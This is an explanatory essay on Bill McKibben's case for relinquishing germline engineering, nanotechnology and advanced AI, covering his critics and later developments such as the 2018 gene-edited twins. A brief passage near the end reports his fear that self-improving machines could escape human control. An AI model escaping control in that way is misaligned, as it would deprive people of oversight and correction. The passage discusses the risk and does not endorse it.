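# Bill McKibben's case for giving up advanced AI and human enhancement

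## What did McKibben ask people to give up in Enough, and why?

Bill McKibben (born 1960) is an American environmental writer and climate organizer. He is a former staff writer for The New Yorker, according to his publisher, Penguin Random House, and the magazine excerpted his first book, *The End of Nature* (1989). The book explained global warming to general readers and argued that people had changed the atmosphere everywhere, so no part of nature was still independent of them. It became a national bestseller with twenty foreign editions, according to the bookseller Powell's. McKibben co-founded 350.org, an international climate campaign, in 2008 and founded Third Act, which organizes Americans over sixty to work on climate and democracy, in 2021.

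In *Enough: Staying Human in an Engineered Age*, published in April 2003, McKibben asked people to stop short of three technologies. The first, germline engineering, changes genes in eggs, sperm or early embryos, so that later generations inherit the change. The second was advanced robotics, which for McKibben included machines that would think better than people. The third was advanced nanotechnology, meaning devices that could build almost anything atom by atom. He has since made much the same argument against artificial intelligence.

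### Relinquishment

What McKibben wanted is usually called relinquishment, which means choosing not to develop a possible technology because of what it would do. The word entered this debate through Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems. In his Wired essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Joy traced his unease to meeting the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998. He feared that because robots, engineered organisms and nanoscale machines could all copy themselves, the harm from one accident or malicious act might spread without limit. He also thought a small group could do this damage with knowledge alone, whereas a nuclear weapon requires rare materials and large plants. Danaylov (2010), in *Bill Joy At TED*, quotes his conclusion: "The only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment". Joy meant limiting both products and the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge.

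*Germline Warfare*, in The Nation, observed that McKibben followed this analysis to some extent, and Joy endorsed the book. But Joy worried mostly about things going wrong, while McKibben acknowledged the risk of accidents but focused mostly on the case where everything goes right, the children are healthy and clever, and the machines work as intended. That makes his argument harder to answer with better engineering, but it also makes the argument depend almost entirely on a claim about what makes a life worth living.

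### Effort and meaning

The book opens with the story of a marathon McKibben ran, which he retold in *Too Clever Too Fast Too Happy*, a 2003 essay for The Guardian. At 41 he had trained for months to finish the Ottawa marathon in three hours and twenty minutes, fast enough for a man his age to qualify for the Boston marathon. By about mile 23 he knew that the training had worked but that it wouldn't be enough by itself to get him to the finish. He finished in 3:19:46, according to The Texas Observer's *The End of Genetic Innocence*, and came away with a clearer sense of his own power and frailty.

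McKibben then imagines that his parents had bought him genes that make extra red blood cells. He would reach mile 23 feeling strong, but he couldn't say whether he owed this to his character or to the upgrade.

McKibben claims that the engineered runner's strength belongs partly to whoever designed him, and that the runner could never find out how much. He presses the second claim harder. In the excerpt from *Enough* on his website, he imagines an engineered sixteen-year-old girl who finds herself happy for no clear reason. She may be falling in love, or an artificial chromosome may be raising her serotonin. If her parents also paid for intelligence, that may be why she is asking: "She won't be sure if even the questions are hers." He raises the same doubt about a pianist's daughter with genes for piano playing and a minister's son with genes for piety. The doubt would arise even if the genes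 had little effect, since a child who knows that someone tried to design her has reason enough to wonder.

McKibben puts so much weight on the individual self for historical reasons, which Talbott (2003) sets out with page references in *Me and My Double Helixes*. People once drew meaning from a village, a faith, a family and the natural world around them. The car loosened the tie to the village, television cut people off from their neighbors, and mass divorce made families less certain. McKibben does not ask whether these changes were good or bad, because they "came upon us like the weather". They left the individual to make meaning out of his own choices and exertions. McKibben calls germline engineering "one liberation too many" because it would take away that source of meaning too.

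McKibben knew that his argument depended on genes mattering a good deal. He granted that they probably do not work as simply as the standard models suggested, but he cited studies of twins raised apart which, by his account, attributed half or more of the variation in intelligence to heredity. That evidence is weaker than he implied. Even if much of the variation among people is inherited, it does not follow that anyone could raise one child's intelligence by installing a few genes, and later research has tied such traits to thousands of variants with tiny effects.

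### The race among parents

McKibben thought that few parents would be able to refuse genetic upgrades for their children, however harmful the upgrades were. The upgrades would improve the way computers do, so each child's would soon be out of date. Gunning, in *Future Fear*, quotes his example of a couple who have a second child five years after the first, when the available package is clearly better, and who must then see their elder child as "a nearly useless copy of Windows 95". David Gelernter, in a Wired review excerpted by Seton Hill University (2003), wrote that if you buy your child 25 extra IQ points, a 50-point boost will be on sale by the time that child has children.

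Much of this scenario came from Lee Silver, a Princeton biologist whose book *Remaking Eden* McKibben explained to lay readers. According to *Posthuman Enough?* (Norgaard, 2004), Silver conceded that individual choices could lead to a genetic race that nobody wins. He expected the race to happen anyway, because he thought enforcing a ban would be draconian or impossible.

A small game illustrates how such a race could work. Its numbers are invented, and McKibben's book does not depend on it. Two families each decide whether to engineer a child. Engineering adds 1 point for benefits that don't depend on anyone else, such as a better memory, and subtracts 2 points for the expense, the medical risk and the loss of meaning that McKibben describes. Being ahead of the other child adds 3 points and being behind subtracts 3, because good schools and jobs are scarce. In each cell, family A's result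 comes first.

| | B refrains | B engineers |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 0, 0 | −3, +2 |
| **A engineers** | +2, −3 | −1, −1 |

If family B refrains, family A gets 2 by engineering its child and 0 by refraining. If B engineers, A gets −1 by engineering and −3 by refraining. A does better by engineering whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore engineer and end at −1, with neither child ahead, when both could have had 0 by refraining. If a new package comes out five years later on the same terms, each family loses another point.

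The table also shows why McKibben didn't think it was enough to let people opt out. A family that refuses alone scores −3, the worst result in the table. He had made the same point about television, in a line the evangelical writer Russell Moore quotes in *Enough Is Not Enough* (2007): you can put the set in the closet, "but you still live in a TV society". If a law imposed an expected penalty of more than 2 points for engineering, refraining would be the better choice whatever the other family did, and both would stay at 0.

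The game is a trap only under two conditions, though. Parents have a reason to engineer when the downside (*c*) is less than the benefit that does not depend on others (*a*) plus the value of being ahead (*b*), and they regret the joint result only when *c* is greater than *a*. Someone who thinks the loss of meaning is imaginary will put *c* at, say, half a point, and then both families are better off when both engineer. So McKibben's argument needs more than the race, which explains why people who share his view of the downside might still engineer their children but gives no reason to share that view.

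### A choice the child cannot undo

McKibben called these "the most anti-choice technologies anyone's ever thought of". Reason's *Enough Already* quotes the line to attack it. Supporters of abortion rights call their opponents "anti-choice", and McKibben was writing for those supporters. He told Salon in *Human beings, as currently constituted, are good enough* (2003) that he wanted progressives to take up the issue.

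McKibben argued that parents lose their liberty first, because the race to enhance children leaves them no safe way to abstain. The child then loses more, because she lives with a decision that she had no part in and cannot reverse. In *Design-A-Kid* (2003), an essay for The Christian Century, he agreed that all parents shape their children, but he thought that growing up is mostly a matter of rebelling against that shaping or making parts of it one's own. A teenager can quit the piano, but she can't stop her cells from making a protein they were engineered to make. He compared engineering to drugging a child from birth, and added that part of the blessing of Prozac "is that you can stop taking it".

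In McKibben's argument, the problem continues into the next generation. Someone designed for athletic drive would presumably want more speed and power for her own children too, and McKibben expected her to lack the inner conflict that might have made her hesitate. This is the most speculative step in the argument. It assumes that genetic engineering can determine what people want as well as what they can do, and he offers little evidence that it ever could.

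He also expected the rich to buy enhancements first. Silver had imagined a future split between the "GenRich" and the "GenPoor", with the genetic gap passed on to their children. McKibben doubted that the political equality in the Declaration of Independence could survive the loss of "the idea that humans are in fact equal". In the Salon interview, he was asked to consider that germline engineering might protect the poor from epidemics like AIDS. He answered that a world that would not find fifty cents a year for malaria bed nets was hardly going to put a fertility clinic in every corner of the developing world. The race and the class divide are compatible if only families who can pay are racing and everyone else drops behind. Still, inequality was not his main complaint. He said the saddest effects had less to do with democracy than with identity and meaning. He would object just as much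 if a government closed the gap between rich and poor by paying for everyone's upgrades.

### Where he drew the line

Discussions of human enhancement usually contrast treatment, which cures illness, with enhancement, which raises abilities or lifespan beyond the normal range. McKibben used that contrast but drew the line slightly differently, between changes that affect only the patient and changes that descendants inherit.

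McKibben accepted somatic gene therapy, which alters cells in a person who is already ill. He also accepted embryo screening for grave conditions such as cystic fibrosis, where a clinic tests several embryos and implants one without the disease, and stem-cell research, provided that safeguards kept cloned embryos from growing into babies. He opposed every alteration of an embryo's genes, including some that most people would call medicine. When the Salon interviewer asked about altering an embryo's genes to prevent diabetes that runs in a family, he said no, and called engineering embryos against problems that may someday develop "the double black diamond ski slope of all slippery slopes."

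His hardest case was a childhood friend, Kathy, who died of cystic fibrosis. Talbott quotes the passage in which McKibben asks himself whether he would have engineered the disease away. He worries that the same technique would soon be "souping up her brains or regulating her temper", and that her kindness would no longer mean what it had. He could refuse the technique because screening already let most couples at risk have a child without the disease. Refusing would still have a drawback for some couples. When both parents have a recessive disease like cystic fibrosis, every embryo has it, so screening cannot help them.

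### Having enough, and saying so

McKibben thought people would lose little by stopping there, at least in rich countries. "We have reached a point of great comfort and ease relative to the past," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Seven Days, a Vermont newspaper. He thought people could cure the sick and feed the hungry with the means they already had or with the steady progress of ordinary medicine, and that neither required a new kind of human being. He did not want to take away antibiotics or smash computers.

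His opponents said that stopping was impossible because people always push on. *Design-A-Kid* describes a 1999 convention at which Max More, a leading transhumanist, read out a letter to Mother Nature. Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to exceed their biological limits. More thanked her briefly, complained of aging, death and poor impulse control, and proposed seven amendments to the human constitution. McKibben answered with the beavers behind his house, which plug any leak they hear because they can do nothing else. People build dams too, but they can also decide against them. Although John Muir lost the fight over the dam at Hetch Hetchy in California, David Brower's campaign kept one out of the Grand Canyon, and in 1999 the United States breached the Edwards Dam in Maine to let fish through. "What makes us special is that we can restrain ourselves," McKibben wrote.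 Refusing germline engineering would therefore both protect human freedom and exercise it, while failing to refuse would partly support More's view that people always push on.

For societies that had turned down a technology, *Enough* looked further back:

- **Ming China.** Between 1405 and 1430 the admiral Zheng He led at least seven voyages as far as Arabia and Somalia, with some 300 ships and nearly 30,000 men. Later emperors burned the fleet and made it a capital offense to build a boat with more than two masts.
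- **Tokugawa Japan.** The country gave up firearms for about two centuries, because the samurai thought guns crude and any peasant could use one.
- **The Amish.** These communities in North America examine each new technology by its effect on their common life, and have turned down tractors and home telephones.

Margaret Atwood's essay on the book in The New York Review of Books adds the atomic bomb to his examples. McKibben admitted, according to The Texas Observer, that the old cases were a stretch, but he thought his contemporaries had one advantage over the Amish, the Chinese and the Japanese. Nobody would have to surrender anything, because "the technologies don't yet exist."

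These precedents show that refusal is possible, but they show less about how a democracy could refuse. In China and Japan, as Reason objected, rulers decided and their subjects obeyed. The Amish choose together, but their choice binds only themselves, and by McKibben's own account of the parents' race that would not be enough. The dams come closer to what he needed, because citizens organized and made a government give up something it had the means to build. But a dam is one large public structure, while fertility clinics are small and number in the thousands. Norgaard also noted that a laboratory could correct a disease or raise an IQ with nearly the same technique.

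### Robots, nanotechnology and AI

*Enough* is mostly about genetic engineering. It covers robotics and nanotechnology "to a lesser extent", according to a Los Angeles Times review quoted on Macmillan's page for the book, and Atwood wrote that artificial intelligence and the merging of people with machines "get a look-in". McKibben relied mainly on what enthusiasts for these technologies had published and did few interviews.

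Kurzweil and Hans Moravec are leading figures in the book, alongside Silver. Kurzweil argued that technical progress compounds, so that a long gentle rise turns sharply upward. McKibben relied on this idea of the "knee of the curve", the point at which change outruns what humans alone can manage. Moravec, a pioneer of robot design, treated machine intelligence as inevitable in his book *Robot*. Booklist (1998) summarized its forecast of four generations of robots, ending with "Exes", or ex-humans, that design and build themselves. McKibben took the statement that people are themselves machines from Rodney Brooks, who worked at MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory. He thought this view explained why so many of these writers could describe the end of the human era without regret, since people who believe that humans were never special have nothing to mourn.

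He put their forecasts side by side. Geneticists were working to make people cleverer while roboticists were "making sure we'll be surpassed", and nanotechnologists were promising that machines would meet every want at the push of a button. "What, in other words, are we being enhanced for?" he asked, in a passage that Gunning quotes. A child with 50 extra IQ points would grow up to find that a machine had several hundred more and that nobody needed her work.

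McKibben made the fullest version of this case about nanotechnology, in *More Than Enough*, an essay for The Ecologist in May 2003. He assumes that the technology does what its proponents hope and that safeguards keep it under control, which he calls "both the best-case scenario and the worst-case scenario". A "universal assembler" would turn dirt into a steak, or record a potato atom by atom and rebuild it on a moon of Jupiter. It would abolish the work of survival, whereas earlier revolutions, such as farming and industry, gave people new ways to do it. Ian Pearson, the futurist at British Telecom, expected people to have "fewer and fewer attributes to sell" and to live better without jobs. Another enthusiast looked forward to embroidery cloth that would sound a gentle alarm at a wrong stitch. McKibben objects that "human meaning is produced by human effort". His example is a neighbor who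 grows organic potatoes and spends the year working out when to plant, water and pick. The neighbor is not rich, but he is "powerfully engaged". An assembler would give him his potatoes but take away his reason for doing that work.

He applied the same argument to death. Together, the three technologies pointed toward immortality, and he conceded that objecting to this was "a little like arguing against ice cream". But he argued that if time never runs out, no moment is the right one for anything, and choices lose their importance.

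McKibben's nanotechnology chapters were weak as forecasting. Semiconductor Digest's *McKibben misses opportunity by focusing on nonexistent 'bots'* (2004) faulted him for not mentioning that many researchers thought assemblers were impossible. This makes his case less urgent but doesn't undermine his moral argument, which is about what we should do if the technology becomes possible.

McKibben's own marathon seems to show that effort can keep its meaning after machines have made it useless. Cars had been faster than runners for a century when he ran in Ottawa, and nobody needed him to cover 26 miles on foot, yet the race meant a great deal to him. He partly recognizes this in the Ecologist essay, where he says that meaning is already in short supply and that people sometimes have to "manufacture it by running marathons". He evidently regards the meaning the potato farmer gets from work that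 other people depend on as real, and the runner's as a substitute. If so, the example that opens *Enough* supports his case against engineered bodies much better than his case against capable machines.

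## Who agreed with Enough, who rejected it, and how strong are the objections?

*Enough* won sympathy on both the left and the right. Salon's review, *Faster! Stronger! Less human!* (2003), suggested calling it "a suicide-prevention manual for the human race". In *Preserving a human future*, a review for a conservative web magazine, Martinovich (2003) agreed that scientists alone should not settle the question, though he found the book less convincing on robots and nanotechnology than on genes. McKibben had hoped for support from both sides, and in *Design-A-Kid* he noted with approval that environmentalists, feminists and human rights activists were joining some conservatives in opposing designer babies. These groups often had quite different reasons for their opposition.

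### Allies with other reasons

Francis Fukuyama, Leon Kass and Michael Sandel were the best-known critics of human enhancement at the time. All three sat on President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, which Kass chaired.

Fukuyama, a political scientist, argued in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that equal rights rest on a human nature that everyone shares. He thought that something beneath accidental differences such as color, class and talent entitles each person to the same respect. He called it Factor X and identified it with the combination of reason, emotion and moral sense typical of the species, rather than any single trait. If engineers changed that combination in some people, the reason for treating everyone as equals would weaken. McKibben also worried about a genetic upper class, but for him this was secondary.

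They also disagreed about the economy. Fukuyama had described liberal democracy, with its market economy, as the end point of history, and he wanted regulators to protect that order by permitting therapy and restricting enhancement. McKibben thought the consumer economy was a large part of the trouble. In *Passing On*, an essay in Creative Nonfiction adapted from the book, he writes that cheap fossil fuel has made Americans the first people with no practical need of their neighbors. He says they have half as many close friends as Americans had fifty years earlier and have come to believe that each individual is "the sum total of meaning". People who believe that, he argues, will panic at the thought of death and buy whatever promises to prevent it.

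Kass, a physician turned philosopher, argued in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997), an essay against human cloning, that revulsion can express a wisdom people cannot fully put into words. He thought that making a child to specification turned begetting into manufacture and offended human dignity. He had also defended mortality, because he thought an endless life would lose its seriousness. McKibben shares the complaint about manufacture and nearly all of the view about death, but he doesn't ask anyone to trust their disgust. That's to his credit, since many people once felt disgust at interracial marriage too. McKibben would also have allowed cloning embryos for stem cells once safeguards were in place, while Kass wanted to ban it altogether.

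Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, published *The Case Against Perfection* as an essay in 2004 and as a book in 2007. He argued that enhancement expresses a wish for mastery, which makes it harder for parents to accept a child as a gift. He reached much the same conclusion as McKibben but rejected two of McKibben's favorite arguments. Sandel thinks a designed child is no less free than any other, because no child chooses her own genes. He also doubts that replacing effort is what makes enhancement wrong. A mediocre basketball player who trains harder than Michael Jordan does not deserve more admiration than Jordan, so effort can't be all we value in sport.

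If Sandel is right, McKibben could give up his claim about the engineered runner and still have a reason to oppose engineering children. But Sandel's objection to parents who want mastery over their children is not much use against a machine that takes over a farmer's work, whereas McKibben's argument from effort applies to both cases.

McKibben came to the subject through environmentalism. The Nation's reviewer saw *Enough* as an extension of *The End of Nature*, with human nature now under threat instead of the wild. In *Bill McKibben interviewed by Marcy Darnovsky*, the two later discussed how climate change and human biotechnology might both be part of one process, the technological remaking of the natural world. Darnovsky worked at the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable genetic engineering.

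McKibben's restraint also has a religious source. He is a Christian, and in *Design-A-Kid* he traces the idea of limits to the Sabbath, when God judged the world good and stopped working. He also cites Jesus in the desert, who refused to turn stones into bread for "the nanotechnologist of his day". Moore, the evangelical writer, had expected to disagree with an environmentalist who advocated population control, but he often found himself saying "Amen". He complained that McKibben seldom separates appropriate technologies from utopian ones. His deeper disagreement was with the ending of *Enough*, in which McKibben jogs past his neighbors' houses at night and reflects that the world, though neither perfect nor fair, is enough. "And yet clearly it is not," Moore replied. He was closer to the transhumanists than to McKibben in thinking that people who fear death are right to want something better,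 but he thought they should look for it in God.

### Does enhancement take away choice?

Ronald Bailey, who reviewed the book for the libertarian magazine Reason, thought McKibben had freedom "exactly backward". He argued that a child with a strong immune system and a clever brain can do more, so she has more choices. He also pointed out that nobody consents to their genes, whether or not their parents chose them. A child whose genes are left to chance might inherit her grandmother's early heart disease, and Bailey expected that few children would resent parents who had prevented it.

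McKibben's reply depends on the difference between traits that arise by chance and traits that someone designed. His engineered sixteen-year-old can suspect that someone else is responsible for her cheerfulness, whereas a girl who was simply born cheerful has nobody to suspect. His best examples are traits that shape a person's choices rather than add to her abilities. He quotes Gregory Stock, a leading advocate of genetic enhancement at UCLA, who imagined that a devout parent might want a child "even more religious and resistant to temptation". McKibben asks what such a child would be obeying, apart from her own proteins. He is convincing about piety, although Bailey is convincing about immune systems. A law that allowed general-purpose improvements but banned the design of temperament would address much of this complaint, although it would not stop parents from competing to enhance their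 children.

Bailey's argument from genetic testing is harder to answer. McKibben had joked that engineered people would not need to discover their limits by striving, because they could look up their design specifications. But anyone who reads her own genome can look up something similar. If freedom depends on not knowing, Bailey argued, cheap testing will destroy it without any engineering. Tens of millions of people have since bought genetic tests, with little sign that they feel less in control of their lives. This is only mild evidence for Bailey, because the tests still predict character badly. McKibben can also reply that reading a genome is different from designing one. That reply preserves his point about the parents' intentions, but I don't think it supports the idea that self-knowledge spoils effort.

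Several critics thought McKibben overestimated how much genes shape people. Bailey pointed out that identical twins correlate only 60 to 70 percent on traits such as intelligence, personality and weight. The reviewer in NetFuture, a newsletter about technology and society, objected under the heading "We Are Not Our DNA". In Leonardo Digital Reviews, George Gessert called McKibben's concept of the self "nostalgic and dubious" and saw no convincing evidence that life would stop surprising engineered people.

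McKibben can still appeal to the child's doubt, but if that doubt rests on a mistake about genetics, learning the biology could relieve it, so he does need genes to matter. Bailey has a milder version of the same problem, because the less genes matter, the less parents can gain by paying to change them.

Bailey defended parents' liberty to enhance their children with McKibben's own example, the Amish. They choose only for themselves, and Bailey thought people who dislike enhancement could do the same. McKibben's answer is that parents would be drawn into a race to keep up with each other, which Bailey's review does not address. But this argument applies only to advantages that depend on being ahead of someone else. A child who resists malaria does not make the child next door worse off, and may even protect her. So the argument could justify banning upgrades to height or test scores, but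 not every upgrade McKibben wanted to ban.

Bailey also answered Fukuyama's concern, arguing that enhancement would leave political equality intact because that equality rests on people's ability to tell right from wrong, which does not depend on IQ. He also expected upgrades to become cheap and to narrow the gaps that chance creates. His argument seems right to me as philosophy, but McKibben's worry is partly about behavior, and people have often denied equal treatment to others over differences much smaller than the ones he imagined.

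### Suffering, death and the underground laboratory

Ray Kurzweil replied to McKibben in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The singularity is a predicted point at which machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. Kurzweil expected it in 2045 and looked forward to it. He objected that anyone who thinks the world already has enough technology is ignoring the suffering that further progress could relieve. Fight Aging!'s *Kurzweil, Radical Life Extension at the Futurist* quotes his underlying claim that only technology "has the scale to confront problems such as poverty, disease, pollution".

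Fight Aging!, a website that campaigns for longer healthy lives, adds that a hundred thousand people die every day and that each day of delay does harm. That is about 36 million deaths a year. If aging causes two-thirds of them, a ban that delayed a real cure for aging by one year would lead to roughly 24 million deaths, whether the cure was due in 2030 or 2090. If no such cure is possible, the ban would cause none of these deaths. Kurzweil (2006), in *The near-term inevitability of radical life extension and expansion*, was sure that a cure was coming soon.

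McKibben has two replies. One is that rich countries could pay for malaria bed nets now and don't. The other is that he never proposed to stop ordinary medicine, and in 2023 he added that faster medical progress could wait. I think this defense works quite well for germline engineering, since a ban on it would leave most of medicine alone. It works less well for AI and nanotechnology, which might produce treatments for people with diseases that nobody can cure now and that bed nets don't prevent.

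The two men disagree more deeply about aging itself, because McKibben does not want the cure. In *Passing On* he accepts the slow lengthening of life that ordinary science brings but wants to keep an outer limit of about 120 years. Bailey had called immortality "a self-correcting problem", since anyone who found endless life empty could choose to die. That answers the worry about boredom well, but McKibben was also thinking of children, and of the "daily, joyful heroism" of raising someone who will take your place. He quotes Michael West, who ran a cloning company and who, when asked whether immortality would overcrowd the planet, proposed "to limit new entrants to the human race". Bailey's argument does not address this concern, because one person's option to die does nothing for the children whom other people decide not to have.

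Kurzweil also objected on practical grounds that only a worldwide totalitarian government could stop these technologies. Even then, he thought, the least responsible people would continue the work underground without oversight, while responsible scientists would not be developing defenses. He accepted what he called fine-grained relinquishment, such as a ban on nanoscale devices that can copy themselves in the natural environment. So he agreed with McKibben that people can and sometimes should refuse a technology, but disagreed about how much to refuse.

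The best reply is that some technologies are harder to hide than others. A clinic that engineers embryos needs doctors and patients, and the children born from those embryos will grow up and see other doctors. Governments can prevent a market without catching every offender, because if only a few families can break the law, most parents don't need to engineer their own children to keep up.

### Posthuman dignity

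The philosopher Nick Bostrom put McKibben among the "bioconservatives", a label that mostly opponents use for people who would restrict enhancement on moral grounds. In *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005), he separated two meanings of dignity. The first is the moral status that entitles everyone to respect. Bostrom saw no reason why posthumans, people with technologically enhanced abilities far beyond those of present humans, should lack this status or why ordinary humans should lose it. He suggested that a hunter-gatherer might already think of us as posthuman, yet we have not lost our moral standing. The second is a kind of excellence or nobility, which Bostrom thought posthumans might have more of than we do.

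This objection is stronger against Kass and Fukuyama than against McKibben, who can agree that an engineered girl deserves the same respect as anyone else. He objects to what her parents did to her. The claim about excellence challenges him more. *Design-A-Kid* quotes Bostrom, who predicted at a 1999 transhumanist convention love "stronger, purer and more secure than any human has yet harbored". McKibben answers that love and faith are worth having partly because people are pulled in several directions and have to choose. He calls this inner tension "consciousness" and argues that someone designed for piety would barely feel temptation.

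McKibben overstates this. Some people are born with an easy temper, and nobody thinks their kindness is worthless. Bailey's enhanced rock climber could simply find harder cliffs. McKibben's argument depends on parents using the technology to make their children's lives easier and less conflicted. They probably often would, but this prediction about what parents would buy doesn't show that a posthuman life must be empty.

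Bostrom also gave a reason to regard McKibben's program as dangerous. In IEET's *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007), he defines an existential risk as one that would either destroy intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Humanity could therefore survive and still suffer an existential disaster if it permanently lost the chance to become posthuman. One of his examples is a misguided world government that stops technological progress. A permanent, worldwide version of *Enough* would seem to fit this description. But the refusals McKibben admired were not permanent, since China eventually built large ships again and Japan went back to guns. A ban that each generation can reconsider takes away much less than Bostrom feared, though people who die while it is in force still lose their chance to become posthuman.

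McKibben and Bostrom both spoke at the first Singularity Summit, a free one-day event at Stanford on May 13, 2006. Yudkowsky (2006) announced the program to a mailing list in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*. Kurzweil was the keynote speaker, and the other speakers listed included the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler and Max More, with McKibben due to appear from Maine on a life-size 3D display. The *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* gives the title of his talk as "Being good enough", but written accounts of it contain little detail. A live blogger quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford* reported that he criticized people who seek immortality, urged the audience to aim to live instead of aiming to live forever, and argued that people were less happy than fifty years before.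 The blogger called this "a remarkably shallow platitude". The roundup also includes an observation that the most "reactionary" views got the loudest applause, and an attendee writing on Daily Kos was stunned by how reactionary many speakers and listeners were. Neither account mentions McKibben by name in this context, so it isn't clear that the applause was for him. Three days before the summit, Hibbard (2006), in *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, complained that nobody on the program would argue for regulating intelligent machines. He thought McKibben's total ban would be shameful as well as politically impossible.

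### The edited babies of 2018

The book's expectation about how soon scientists might make heritable changes to humans can now be checked against events. The British edition's blurb, reproduced by the bookseller Awesome Books, said they might make such a change to a human egg or sperm cell "in the next few years". McKibben wrote in *Design-A-Kid* that plenty of scientists expected attempts in the near future. In a 2003 letter quoted by The Texas Observer, a Harper's reader disagreed that science was anywhere close and suggested that such powers "may never be possible". Even Stock told MIT Technology Review that designer babies were science fiction for the immediate future. He thought they required "something worth doing and a safe, reliable way of doing it", and that neither existed.

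In November 2018, fifteen years after Enough was published, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. He had used CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, to try to disable CCR5, a gene that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but clinics already had a way to prevent him from passing it on. The edits also did not reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people, so nobody knew how well they would work or what else they might do. McKibben had expected this too soon, and the Harper's reader was wrong to doubt that it could happen, though disabling one gene is far simpler than raising IQ.

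More than a hundred scientists in China condemned the experiment, and in March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in Nature for a temporary global moratorium on heritable editing. In December 2019, a Chinese court found that He Jiankui and his colleagues had forged ethics documents and sentenced him to three years in prison. A third edited child had been born by then.

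The law has mostly moved in McKibben's direction. Since March 2021 China's criminal code has punished implanting an edited embryo with up to seven years in prison. No US statute makes heritable editing a crime, but since late 2015 Congress has repeatedly renewed a budget clause that keeps the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial of it. In 2020 Françoise Baylis and colleagues examined the policies of 96 countries and found that 75 prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five of them with exceptions, and that none expressly permitted it.

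A small team did get around the rules in secret, as Kurzweil would have expected, but the punishment seems to have deterred others. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist who said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness, did not go ahead, and by the end of 2025 no further births from edited embryos were publicly known.

So far, however, governments have only had to refuse something risky that offers parents very little. Stock's two conditions remain unmet, and the race among parents can't begin until someone can sell them an advantage. McKibben's argument was about engineering that works, which will be far harder to refuse. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million from investors to study whether heritable editing could be made safe enough to prevent disease.

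McKibben sounded a little less absolute after gene-edited babies were born in China. In an interview with Heim (2019), *Why climate activist Bill McKibben is concerned about AI and genetic engineering*, he still warned that an engineered child would be outdated by the time a younger sibling was born, though he now compared the older child to an iPhone 6 instead of Windows 95. He still called designing people "a very, very poor idea", but added that if people were going to do it, they should have "a very full public discussion first".

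The race may also start without gene editing. McKibben accepted screening embryos for grave disease, and clinics can use the same procedure to choose among healthy embryos. By 2024 the American start-up Heliospect Genomics was offering to rank couples' embryos by predicted IQ. The likely gains are small, because a couple can only choose among the embryos they have. Still, parents who pay for such a ranking are competing in much the way he feared.

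## How does McKibben compare the danger of AI with climate change?

In April 2019, five months after He Jiankui announced the birth of the gene-edited twins, McKibben published *Falter: Has the Human Game Begun to Play Itself Out?* The book returns to the argument of *Enough*, but sets AI and germline engineering beside climate change, the subject of most of his working life. In its opening note, posted by Macmillan as *An Opening Note on Hope*, he calls *Falter* bleaker in some ways than *The End of Nature* because, thirty years later, people were in deeper trouble.

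McKibben calls the whole of human life and culture the "human game." He told The Intercept, in *Bill McKibben on How Climate Crises and New Technologies Will Change…* (2019), that he chose the word "game" because a game has no goal outside itself. The only aim is to keep playing, and if possible to play well, which for him means living with dignity and making sure others can too. Climate change shrinks the board by leaving fewer places where people can live and work. AI and genetic engineering threaten the players, because the beings who carry on may no longer be human in the sense he cares about.

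McKibben thinks the present is different because of what he calls "leverage". A reckless ruler or company could once ruin a region, but now a few people can change the atmosphere or the human genome for everyone who comes later. He thinks ideas have leverage too. In Sierra's *Bill McKibben Talks About "Falter"* (2019), he argues that the novelist Ayn Rand, who celebrated individualism and despised government, found her most powerful admirers in the United States just when that country mattered most. He blames the same libertarian outlook for the behavior of oil magnates and of Silicon Valley, whose leaders have decided they may remake the world "without asking the rest of us". This explanation fits Exxon better than it fits the Shenzhen biophysicist He Jiankui or the Chinese AI companies, who did not need Rand's ideas to have such leverage.

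In 2019 McKibben treated superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, as a possible danger but not the main one. He told Heim that machines built to keep improving would soon be beyond human control, and asked why anyone expected them to have our interests at heart. He offered slight evidence, citing a Microsoft chatbot that picked up racism and misogyny from its users before the company shut it down. He told The Intercept that such fears "may or may not be real" and worried him less than the assault on human meaning and purpose. He added in Scientific American's *Environmental Thinker Bill McKibben Sounds Warning on Technology* (2019) that even AI that works as intended would supplant people as "the measure of meaning in the world".

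McKibben put climate change first because, he told The Intercept, it "could make everything else moot". People need a livable planet before they can worry about what their lives mean. But a machine that escaped human control could do the same, so this reason for ranking climate first holds only as long as such an escape looks unlikely.

### Good enough without AI

By March 2023 McKibben was taking that possibility more seriously. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and he took a day off from "fretting about the thermometer" to write *Regular Old Intelligence is Sufficient* for his newsletter. This time he began with extinction. The New York Times columnist Ezra Klein had asked AI developers why they were building something they thought so dangerous, and many answered that they felt a responsibility to bring a new form of intelligence into the world. McKibben thought this was a cultist's answer,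 and that the cultist was "probably the kind with stock options".

The benefit of AI that enthusiasts mentioned most often was protein folding, where a program from the company DeepMind predicts the shapes of proteins and so speeds up the search for drugs. McKibben objected that they treated faster as better without saying why. He argued that the sun will last for billions of years, so people have time to work out the proteins themselves if they avoid extinction. Enthusiasts also hoped AI would help with climate change, but he replied that engineers had already made solar and wind the cheapest power on earth, and that people lacked the compassion to install them quickly. He thought people lose themselves in an art when they work at the limit of their ability, however low, so a program that draws pictures for them takes away the pleasure along with the struggle.

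McKibben concluded that "humans are good enough" and that the power to leave things unbuilt, which he had praised in *Enough*, is perhaps our highest calling. He backed an open letter, then circulating, that called for a pause in training more powerful AI systems.

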